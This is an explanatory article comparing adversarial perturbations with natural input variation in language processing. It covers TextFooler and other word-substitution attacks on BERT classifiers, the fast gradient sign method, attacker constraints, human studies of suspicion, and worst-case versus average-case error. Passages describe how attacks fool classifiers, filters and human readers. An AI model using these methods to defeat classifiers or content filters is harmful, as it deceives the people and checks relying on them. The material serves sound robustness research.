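# Adversarial perturbations and natural input variation in language processing: how they differ and why the difference matters for measuring robustness

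## Two ways an input can change without changing its meaning

A language-processing system is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Some of these changes are natural variation, which arises when people misspell words, edit their sentences or phrase the same request differently, without thinking about the software that will read the result. Others are adversarial perturbations, which somebody finds by looking for wording that makes the software fail. Both kinds can make a system fail on text that a human reader understands easily, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often discuss them together. But measuring how often a system fails on ordinary typos is different from measuring how often a determined attacker can break it.

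In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran the one-line film review "Perfect performance by the actor" through a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts texts into positive and negative. This one was built on the language model BERT. A classifier computes a score for each class, which can be read as a probability, and chooses the class with the highest score. The review scored 99% positive.

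Now suppose that a reviewer in a hurry drops a letter and posts "Perfect perfomance by the actor". The typo has nothing to do with the classifier. It may lower the score or even lead to a wrong verdict, but only by chance. Morris and colleagues got another version, "Spotless performance by the actor", from TextFooler, a program designed to find rewordings that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier scored it 100% negative.

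Both edits are perturbations, meaning changes to an input that should leave the correct answer the same, but they arose in different ways. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction and tries near-synonyms for the important ones. It discards candidates that change the part of speech or, by an automatic measure, differ too much in meaning. It stops when the candidates run out or the prediction changes, and "spotless" is in the review because it changed the prediction.

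Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT. They combined human judgements of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. A classifier that changes its prediction under such an attack has not obviously made a mistake, because the meaning of the text has changed too.

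### How the idea arose in image recognition

Most of the vocabulary for such attacks comes from work on images and relies on two more terms, loss and gradient. During training, a program compares a model's output with the correct answer and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient lists, for each quantity the loss depends on, how fast the loss would rise if that quantity went up slightly. Developers normally compute the gradient for the model's parameters, or weights, and then nudge each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can compute it for the input instead, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe as taking gradients with respect to pixels instead of weights. The attacker then nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, leaving the model unchanged.

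In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues used numerical optimisation to alter images that a network had classified correctly so that it got them wrong. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that on some datasets people could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals. They also proposed an explanation for adversarial examples and a way to generate them with much less computation.

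The explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products to get w·x. Suppose we add a perturbation η to the input x, with no entry larger than ε in magnitude. The output then changes by w·η. This change is largest when η = ε·sign(w), which raises each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. If the input has n pixels and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the output changes by εmn, so the total grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, a thousand pixels shift the output by 0.7, and a hundred thousand shift it by 70.

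Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the trick to work. They put the gradient of the loss J in place of the weights:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. In the picture that made it famous, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network's answer goes from "panda", at 58% confidence in the rounded figures on the University of Toronto slides, to "gibbon" at 99%.

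The same arithmetic explains why random noise has so little effect. Random changes push the output up about as often as down, so over many pixels they largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested noise as a defence, using networks that read handwritten digits. Their adversarial changes made an ordinarily trained network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

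Because of this history, the word "adversarial" came to imply three things about a change to an input. Viewers did not notice the change, it was at least approximately the worst one possible within its size limit, and computing it required the model's gradient and therefore access to its parameters, which security researchers call white-box access. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) still describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample and often imperceptible to humans. NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, but rates black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most query the model, as the most practical.

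The three properties never had to go together. The 2014 experiments changed handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the range from "no ink" to "ink", which left the digits easy to read but made the changes plainly visible. Text had adversarial examples years before images did. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. Spammers misspelled the words that filters look for and added words typical of legitimate mail, which they guessed from a reference vocabulary. These edits were visible, and guessing the words did not require access to the filter's parameters.

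The film review example also relaxes the requirement that a change be invisible. Anyone who compares "perfect" with "spotless" sees two different words, and a reader would probably be more likely to miss the accidental typo. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for Morris and colleagues' TextAttack software, explains that two texts cannot be indistinguishable unless they are identical. Attacks on text therefore replace invisibility with other constraints, such as keeping the meaning. TextFooler needs only the classifier's responses to queries, not its parameters or gradients. It stops once a rewording works, even if another would do more damage.

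### One frame for both kinds of change

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes both kinds of change using two distributions, each of which specifies how likely every possible example is to occur. Developers train a model f on pairs (x, y), each a text with its correct label, from a distribution D, then test it on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′. The model's robustness is its accuracy on D′, the expected share of pairs for which f(x′) = y′. Any difference between D and D′ is a distribution shift.

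For example, D might contain film reviews by experts and D′ long reviews by ordinary filmgoers. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifiers do poorly on this combination.

Wang and colleagues separate the two lines of research by how D′ comes about. Researchers on adversarial robustness construct D′ by perturbing x into some nearby x′, and they usually assume that the label stays the same (y′ = y). Researchers on natural distribution shift use a D′ that already exists, such as text in another dialect, text with grammatical errors, or newly collected data from another domain. Li and colleagues treat adversarial perturbations as a subtle kind of distribution shift, since an attack in effect produces texts from a distribution surrounding the original one.

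The frame makes results easier to compare, because it treats accuracy on misspelled reviews and accuracy under attack as the same sort of quantity. One weakness is that it distinguishes the two kinds of change by whether the text is synthetic or naturally occurring. A program that deletes letters at random therefore counts as adversarial, even though its deletions depend no more on the classifier than a hurried reviewer's typos do.

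The frame also hides whether the changed inputs depend on the model. Reviewers' typos stay the same when a company replaces its classifier, but if the classifier is retrained until "spotless" no longer fools it, a new TextFooler search may find another word that does. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker's procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed D′ to sample. For images, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) draws a similar distinction between "classifier-agnostic" and "classifier-tailored" perturbations, and pairs it with the contrast between average-case and worst-case performance.

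Even so, the inputs are tailored to only one model. For a different classifier, TextFooler's saved output is an ordinary fixed test set. It may be a hard one, since different models often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted for images.

### Adversarial because an adversary supplied it

Gilmer and colleagues, however, define adversarial examples by who supplies the input rather than by tailoring. They adopt the definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which is an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". They interpret this as covering any input an adversary supplies, even one that isn't a change to an existing input, since a spammer can write a message from scratch. (The term "adversarial perturbation" is narrower and covers only changes to an existing input.)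 In the extreme case, which they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs in the hope that the model gets one wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues had a practical reason for such a broad definition. Many papers on defending models cited security as a motivation but assumed an attacker who makes only tiny changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and in July 2018 they reported that they had found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches past copyright detectors openly crop the picture, which their viewers tolerate.

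Applied to text, the definition can make the same sentence adversarial or natural depending on who wrote it and why, which is odd but defensible. "Spotless performance by the actor" is an adversarial example when it comes from somebody trying to break the classifier, and natural variation when a reviewer happens to write it, though the classifier gives the same wrong answer in both cases. Typos are ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues describe attacks that edit single characters as mimicking accidental typos, with "plcae" for "place" among their examples. Nobody could tell from the string "plcae" alone whether a person mistyped it or an attack program produced it.

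European law relies on intent too. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A separate paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this as a split between unintentional causes, which the Act puts under robustness, and intentional actions, which it puts under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. EU law is also inconsistent about the split, because the older Cybersecurity Act counts unintentional causes as cyberthreats as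 well. The AI Act applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, so companies have some time to work out what they must test.

Intent is less useful as a criterion for measurement than for legislation, where it may be the right way to decide which duties a company owes. A model's response to a text does not depend on why someone wrote it, and an engineer who runs TextFooler on her own classifier means it no harm. She is simulating an attacker, so she has to decide how noticeable the changes may be, whether to search for the worst of them or settle for a sample, and how much access to the model to allow. These decisions concern the same three properties that image research had combined. Which of them, if any, distinguishes adversarial perturbation from natural variation in text?

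## Imperceptibility in text

For images, a change can be defined as imperceptible if no pixel changes by more than a small limit ε. This limit only roughly matches what people can see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a whole picture by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change, because so many pixels take on new values. Researchers also describe some attacks that drop the limit as imperceptible, but *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark built on more than 30,000 crowdsourced ratings, reports that people easily tell images altered by these "unrestricted" attacks from authentic ones.

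A pixel's brightness can change slightly, from 120 to 121, but no character lies between "a" and "b", so the smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Anyone who compares "perfomance" with "performance" letter by letter will find the difference. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) made this point about single characters and single words in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, and added that text has no standard measure of distance that could replace the pixel limit.

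People who read a film review normally see only one version, so they can notice a change only if it makes the text look odd. They may skim over a missing letter, and a synonym that fits its sentence leaves nothing to notice. Researchers have therefore asked whether the altered text keeps the meaning of the original, which people can judge only by comparing the two versions, or whether it seems suspicious on its own.

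Different texts look different, with one exception. Computers store characters as numbers, and some characters with different numbers look the same on a screen. The Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, for example, both have a letter that looks like "a". A program can therefore treat two strings as different when a reader cannot tell them apart, which is the closest that text comes to the altered panda. Attackers can exploit this, but invisible differences also arise by accident. Software can store "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and which form ends up in a document depends on the keyboard, the operating system or the program that someone copied the text from.

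### What attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues replaced the single requirement of invisibility with five "action spaces", each a set of inputs that an attacker may submit. The spaces differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what requirements the submitted input must meet.

| Action space | Starting point | Condition on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
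| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People cannot detect any change | No compelling case as of July 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content stays the same | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
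| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or payload | Spam that delivers an advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Anything that unlocks a stolen phone through its face recognition |

TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program from the film review example, works under the second set of rules because it is given an existing review and must preserve its meaning. Spammers have more freedom because they only need to get their advertisement through.

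The conditions also depend on the people around the system. Viewers of the pirated match want the attacker to succeed, but the security guards do not, so the disguise has to look like an ordinary face. Some attackers have to meet more than one condition at once. A phishing email, for example, has to get past the filter, make its fraudulent request and look plausible to the recipient.

Gilmer and colleagues drew most of their examples from images, sound and software. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, adapted the scheme to text. In their definition, an attack on a model F starts from an input x that F handles correctly and looks for an altered version x_adv. The attack succeeds if x_adv achieves the attacker's goal, such as a wrong classification, and also satisfies every constraint in a list C₁, …, Cₙ. The constraints come in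 four kinds, which they illustrate with versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that each break one of them:

- Semantics: the meaning has to stay the same. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" changes it.
- Grammaticality: the change must not introduce grammatical errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two strings have to share most of their characters. "Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is still readable but needs too many edits.
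- Non-suspicion: the text has to look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but nobody would expect "gonna" from Shakespeare.

An attacker chooses constraints to suit the situation. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, whereas people who download an illegal PDF know that somebody has tampered with it and do not care. The setting also affects what looks suspicious, because a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework may look strange in an academic paper.

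The semantics constraint is meant to keep the correct answer the same, and it usually does. Morris and colleagues give an exception in which the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, so replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. This problem hardly arises for images, because a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. In text, a single word can reverse the answer, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) stress in *Elephant in the Room*. An attack on a sentiment classifier could "succeed" every time by replacing "amazing" with "awful", so they argue that people have to check whether the original label still applies.

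Translation systems need a different test, since their output is a sentence and there is no class to flip. Michel and colleagues propose that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source language and destroy it in the target language. To measure this, they take a similarity score between 0 and 1 and apply it on both sides. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and the altered source sentence. On the target side, let s be the similarity between the system's original translation and a reference translation, and s′ the similarity between its translation of the altered sentence and the same reference. The relative damage to the translation is

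d_tgt = (s − s′) / s

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack's success is s_src + d_tgt, and a total above 1 means that the translation lost more than the source did. Suppose that an edit lowers the translation's score from 0.6 to 0.3, so that d_tgt is 0.5. If the edited source sentence still has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the total is 1.3 and the system has a case to answer. With a similarity of only 0.4 the total is 0.9, and the attacker has mostly spoiled the input.

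Michel and colleagues compared three attacks that could each change up to three words per sentence. The first could substitute any word, the second could choose only among the ten words that the translation system represented most similarly to the original, and the third could only swap letters inside a word or, failing that, repeat its last letter. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the first attack replaced "pourquoi" with the French for "building", the second replaced it with the French for "interrogate", and the third changed it to "Puorquoi". On an older type of French-to-English system that worked with whole words, the average totals were about 1.00, 0.93 and 1.10, respectively. Only the letter-swapping attack had an average total above 1 for every system and language they tested.

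The most noticeable edits thus did best at preserving the meaning while damaging the translation. This may be partly because the similarity score counts shared sequences of characters, so it penalizes misspellings only lightly. With another score, substituting similar words kept the text closer to the original than swapping letters did for Czech and German, but not for French.

### Letting software judge the meaning

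An attack program may try more candidate wordings for each text than people could check, so it relies on automatic measures of similarity, which are often wrong. Michel and colleagues had people rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed) and compared the ratings with three standard measures from translation research. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

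Many attacks, including TextFooler, use a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The attack program compares the lists for the original and altered sentences by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and accepts the altered sentence if the similarity exceeds a threshold. But the encoder is itself a language model that can be fooled. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" follows. When the second sentence was changed to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly switched to "contradiction". The encoder gave the two versions of the second sentence a similarity of 0.93, so an attack program would have recorded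 a successful attack even though the model had made no mistake.

Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, because it causes an error in the measure that is supposed to check the attack. To see how common such cases are, he ran a search that replaced at least three words with their opposites while keeping the similarity high, and compared it with an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers. The ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often at any threshold, and Morris took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be genuine. The comparison doesn't quite support that, because his search had to reverse several words and still produce a likely-sounding sentence, whereas a synonym attack can spoil the meaning by accident with one badly chosen word.

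Human annotators have judged attack outputs more harshly than automatic metrics have. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to alter texts so that classifiers mislabel them. The entry did far better on automatic scores of meaning preservation than with human annotators, who judged that only 11% of its altered texts kept their meaning. The figure is low partly because the annotators judged each text as a whole. The texts averaged six sentences, so one damaged sentence could make a text fail even if the rest kept its meaning.

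Measures of fluency have similar faults. Xu and colleagues first used a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated some nearly incoherent strings as very acceptable. They switched to a measure based on the probability a language model assigns to a sentence, which agreed better with human readers.

### What readers make of the attacks

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms and were claimed to produce natural-looking text with the same meaning. Judges saw the original and altered texts and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the threshold of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one failure, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly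 romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. An automatic checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's outputs and about a third of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make. One type, as in "want to knew", appeared twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered versions.

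In a separate test, judges saw original film-review sentences mixed with TextFooler's versions and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They classified 69.2% of all the sentences, original and altered, correctly, while random guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters without changing its search procedure. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced an error detected by the grammar checker. Judges now agreed on average that the film reviews kept their meaning (4.18, up from 3.37), and their accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. The attack success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified reviews that the attack can alter so that the model misclassifies them, fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On four other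 datasets it fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

The two filters on meaning caused nearly all of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity filter, the attack's success rate on film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence filter raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to just 11.6%.

This changes how to interpret the success rates reported for earlier synonym attacks. These rates depend on both how easily the classifier fails and how much damage to the text the attack's filters allow, and a reader cannot separate the two without knowing the filters. The original TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against TextFooler's 10.6% under the strict settings, so TextFooler's earlier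 advantage had come from looser filters.

However, 10.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often the classifier fails on faithful rewordings. It may be too low, because filters strict enough to remove most bad rewordings probably remove many good ones too, and the program only tried swapping single words. It may also be too high, because the rating of 4.18 is an average, and some of the surviving rewordings still changed the meaning. The true rate could be well above 10.6%, but the experiment gives little support for one near 86.6%.

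#### A larger survey

Morris and colleagues used only a few judges. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about the outputs of nine attacks that change words. The texts were reviews of films and local businesses, none longer than 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts in random order, without seeing the other version of any of them. For each text, participants identified the sentiment and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

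Participants disagreed with the dataset's sentiment label on 28.14% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood these texts. But participants also disagreed with the label on 11.22% of the original texts. Some reviews are ambiguous, and some labels are presumably wrong. The attacks can therefore account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points.

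That excess varies widely between attacks. For two of them, BAE and CLARE, participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 55.4% of the texts, which is close to chance. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits most contexts where "wonderful" does. For TextFooler, agreement was 85.9%, not significantly different from the 88.8% for the original texts, and three other attacks had similar results.

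TextFooler does well here despite its poor ratings for preserving meaning, including a mediocre 2.47 out of 4 in this same survey, because a sentence can lose much of its meaning and still be a clearly positive review. A classifier that calls such a review negative has made a mistake. This also limits what follows from the claim by Hauser and colleagues that nearly all word-substitution attacks fail to preserve meaning, since for a task as coarse as sentiment, the original label is often still correct after the meaning has changed. Xu and colleagues had concluded from their own human ratings that attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment, which looks right for some of the nine attacks but wrong as a general rule.

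The headline result on suspicion was that participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but they also said this of 21.4% of the originals. Since they saw equal numbers of each, they were right about 69% of the time overall. The judges in the earlier study by Morris and colleagues had almost exactly the same accuracy, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest.

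The questionnaire also put participants on the alert by first explaining that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words, and then asking about alteration for every text. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant has no such warning. The selection of texts probably raised the figure as well, because Dyrmishi and colleagues spread them evenly over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of altered words. Even so, those who suspected a text could identify only 45% of the changed words. Participants flagged 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, compared with 25.5% of those they found very clear.

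#### Degrees of suspicion

A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how sure people are. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked crowdworkers to rate each sentence in a set of film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The set included both original sentences and the outputs of four attacks, and the crowdworkers were told in the instructions that an algorithm had changed some of the sentences to fool another computer system.

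The difference was small. Originals averaged 2.05 and altered sentences 2.42, both on the human side of "uncertain". Raters chose 4 or 5 for 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues note that 27% is much lower than the 60% in the previous survey, and show that the figure rises to 71% if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. But 61% of the originals are also suspicious by that count, so the match with the earlier survey means little.

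Telling raters what to expect made little difference to their scores. In a smaller follow-up, Tonni and colleagues told them, truthfully, that altered sentences outnumbered originals. The average score over all sentences rose from 2.35 to 2.60, the originals still scored lowest, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Raters also often disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43.

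The differences between attacks matter more for the comparison with natural variation. TextFooler averaged 2.24, not significantly above the originals. The Pruthi attack, named after its first author, makes keyboard mistakes and adds, drops or swaps letters. It averaged 2.55. In one example pair, the Pruthi attack changed only "graced" to "gaced", while TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". Tonni and colleagues expected readers to forgive the misspelling as a slip and suspect the TextFooler sentence, and they may well be right about that pair. But on average the misspellings drew more suspicion, perhaps because the attack could change up to half the words in a sentence and the instructions mentioned changed characters.

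None of the usual similarity measures predicted these ratings. Their correlations with suspicion lay between −0.14 and 0.02, so keeping a text close to the original by these measures does little to make it less suspicious. An attacker can, however, target suspicion directly. Tonni and colleagues trained a model on the human ratings and added it to TextFooler as an extra filter. They tested it on 23 sentences for which TextFooler's usual output looked especially suspicious. In 18 cases, most raters thought the filtered version was the one a human had written.

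Other recent studies suggest that readers often miss well-made changes. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, people with experience of academic writing tried to find the altered paragraph in a paper. They had trouble locating synonym substitutions even after learning of the attack, while odd punctuation and altered characters stood out beside a clean copy. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that 244 participants found rewritten false statements as realistic as the original false ones, although they judged each statement against a summary of the event and did not look for signs of tampering. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four raters scored attack sentences generated by a language model at 4.11 out of 5 for naturalness and the originals at 3.93. Four people are too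 few to show that the attacks read better than human writing. But the large surveys tested only programs that change individual words or letters, so their figures may not apply to attacks in which a language model writes the whole sentence.

### Typos are visible and natural

Dyrmishi and colleagues left attacks on single characters out of their survey because people detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. Both reasons apply equally to everyday typos. Readers notice that "perfomance" is misspelled, but it is an ordinary slip by a hurried reviewer. "Spotless performance by the actor" contains no visible error, but a program chose "spotless" because it made a classifier fail. A rule that called noticeable changes adversarial and unnoticed ones natural would misclassify both examples.

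Suspicion is also a poor sign that a text is adversarial. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people suspected about one in five texts that no program had altered. In earlier data from Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought that a computer had altered a real review sentence calling a film a "formula family tearjerker", and five thought the same of TextFooler's version. Some attackers do not try to hide their changes. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022, as Tonni and colleagues recount, that realistic attacks on text do not need to be imperceptible. For example, someone trying to get an insult past a content filter can misspell it blatantly, as long as the target can still read it.

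Whether people notice a change matters when an attacker has to get past a person, as with a phishing email. The need to avoid notice then limits what that attacker can do.

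## Worst-case and average-case error

Image researchers described adversarial changes as the worst ones possible, whereas people who mistype or rephrase a sentence produce whichever version they happen to write. To state this difference exactly, we need two things besides the model f. The perturbation set B(x) contains every version of a text x that counts as allowed, including x itself. A distribution q gives the probability of each version x′ in use. For texts x with correct answers y, this yields three error rates:

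- Error on unchanged inputs: P[f(x) ≠ y], the share of original texts that the model gets wrong.
- Average-case error: P[f(x′) ≠ y] with x′ drawn from q, the expected share of failures when versions turn up at random.
- Worst-case error: P[f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x)], the share of texts that have at least one failing version.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses the corresponding accuracies for text. Standard accuracy is one minus the error on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case error.

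Suppose a test contains four film reviews, each with ten equally likely versions, including the original. The classifier gets every version of two reviews right, fails on one reworded version of the third, and fails on all ten versions of the fourth. Its error on unchanged inputs is 25%, its average-case error is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, and its worst-case error is 50%.

The average-case error cannot exceed the worst-case error as long as q only produces versions inside B(x). A text with at least one failing version in B(x) counts as a full error in the worst case and adds at most that much to the average, while a text with none adds nothing to either rate. The average-case error can be lower than the error on unchanged inputs, because a change sometimes corrects a mistake. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports a classifier that correctly classified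 80.69% of unaltered photographs of house numbers and 85.55% with random noise added.

Worst-case error covers only the changes that someone has chosen to include in the set B(x), so average-case error can exceed it when natural changes fall outside that set. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, studied typos that replace a letter with one next to it on an American keyboard. "Perfomance" is missing a letter, so it is outside this set, and a model that withstands every typo in the set may still fail on it. If a share a of natural changes falls outside B(x), the average-case error can be as high as the worst-case error plus a. A model with a worst-case error of 5% could therefore fail on 25% of natural inputs if a fifth of them lie outside the set.

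All three formulas also assume that y remains the correct answer after the change. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers compare the model's answer to an altered input with either the correct answer to the original, the correct answer to the altered input, or the model's own answer to the original. These comparisons agree if the change preserves the correct answer and the model was right about the original. Otherwise they can give very different error rates, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend using the correct answer to the altered input. For text, this would require someone to label every altered version, so in practice researchers keep the original label and rely on the filters discussed above.

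### One failure in a million

If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible substitutes, there are six choices per position, counting the original word, and 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions of the sentence. If a model fails on one version in a million, a tester who tries 100 versions at random finds a failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01%. She would need roughly 693,000 trials for an even chance. Yet the model fails on almost four billion versions, and the worst-case measure counts the sentence as a full error. If the model fails on none of the 100 versions she tries, she can conclude with 95% confidence that its average error, the share of all versions on which it fails, is less than about 3%.

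Such rare failures can be easy to find with a deliberate search instead of random sampling. Suppose the model fails only if eight particular words are each replaced by one particular substitute, which happens in one version in 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. Each of these substitutes slightly lowers the model's score for the correct answer, and the other substitutes have no effect. An attacker who sees the scores can try each of the 100 possible single-word replacements, then combine the eight that lower the score. The model fails on this 101st query. This method works because the effects add up. In a real network they add up only roughly, and attacks use more elaborate searches.

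Real texts have many more versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word in IMDB film reviews. The median number of versions per review was 10³¹, and the largest was 10²⁷¹.

### Why random changes rarely reach the boundary

The gap between random and chosen changes has a geometric explanation, which is simplest for a linear classifier. The classifier takes an input x of d numbers, computes w·x + b and decides by the sign of the result. The inputs for which the result is zero form the boundary between the two classes. The shortest path from x to the boundary runs parallel to w and has length

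r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Someone who sets out in another direction, at an angle θ to w, approaches the boundary more slowly and has to travel r / |cos θ|.

For a random direction, cos θ typically has a size of about 1/√d. A vector v of length 1 in that direction can be split into d perpendicular components, one of them parallel to w and equal to cos θ. The squares of the components add up to 1, and because all directions are equally likely, each square is 1/d on average. A random perturbation therefore typically has to go about √d times as far as the attacker's.

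For a picture made up of d = 100,000 numbers, √d is about 316. Random noise ten times as long as the attacker's perturbation therefore typically moves the picture only 10/316, or about 3%, of the way to the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d relation with explicit constants and extended it to a case between random and worst-case perturbations, in which m directions are chosen at random and the attacker combines them in the most harmful way. The distance to the boundary is then about √(d/m) times the shortest distance. If m is only 1% of d, the factor is 10, so an attacker who controls a small part of the change does far better than chance. For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measured its curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side,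 and the maximum curvature the theorem allows is proportional to m/d. The boundaries of deep image networks seem flat enough in practice, since the predicted distances closely matched the measured ones.

#### What carries over to text

Text has no directions in this sense, because nobody can move a word part of the way towards a synonym, but a simpler version of the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word, and every available substitution raises or lowers the total by the same amount s. An attacker who changes n words in the harmful direction shifts the total by ns. Random substitutions of n words partly cancel and typically shift it by about s√n. The attacker's advantage is again a square root, here of the number of words changed. It is about 4.5 for 20 words and 16 for a 250-word review, compared with 316 for the picture.

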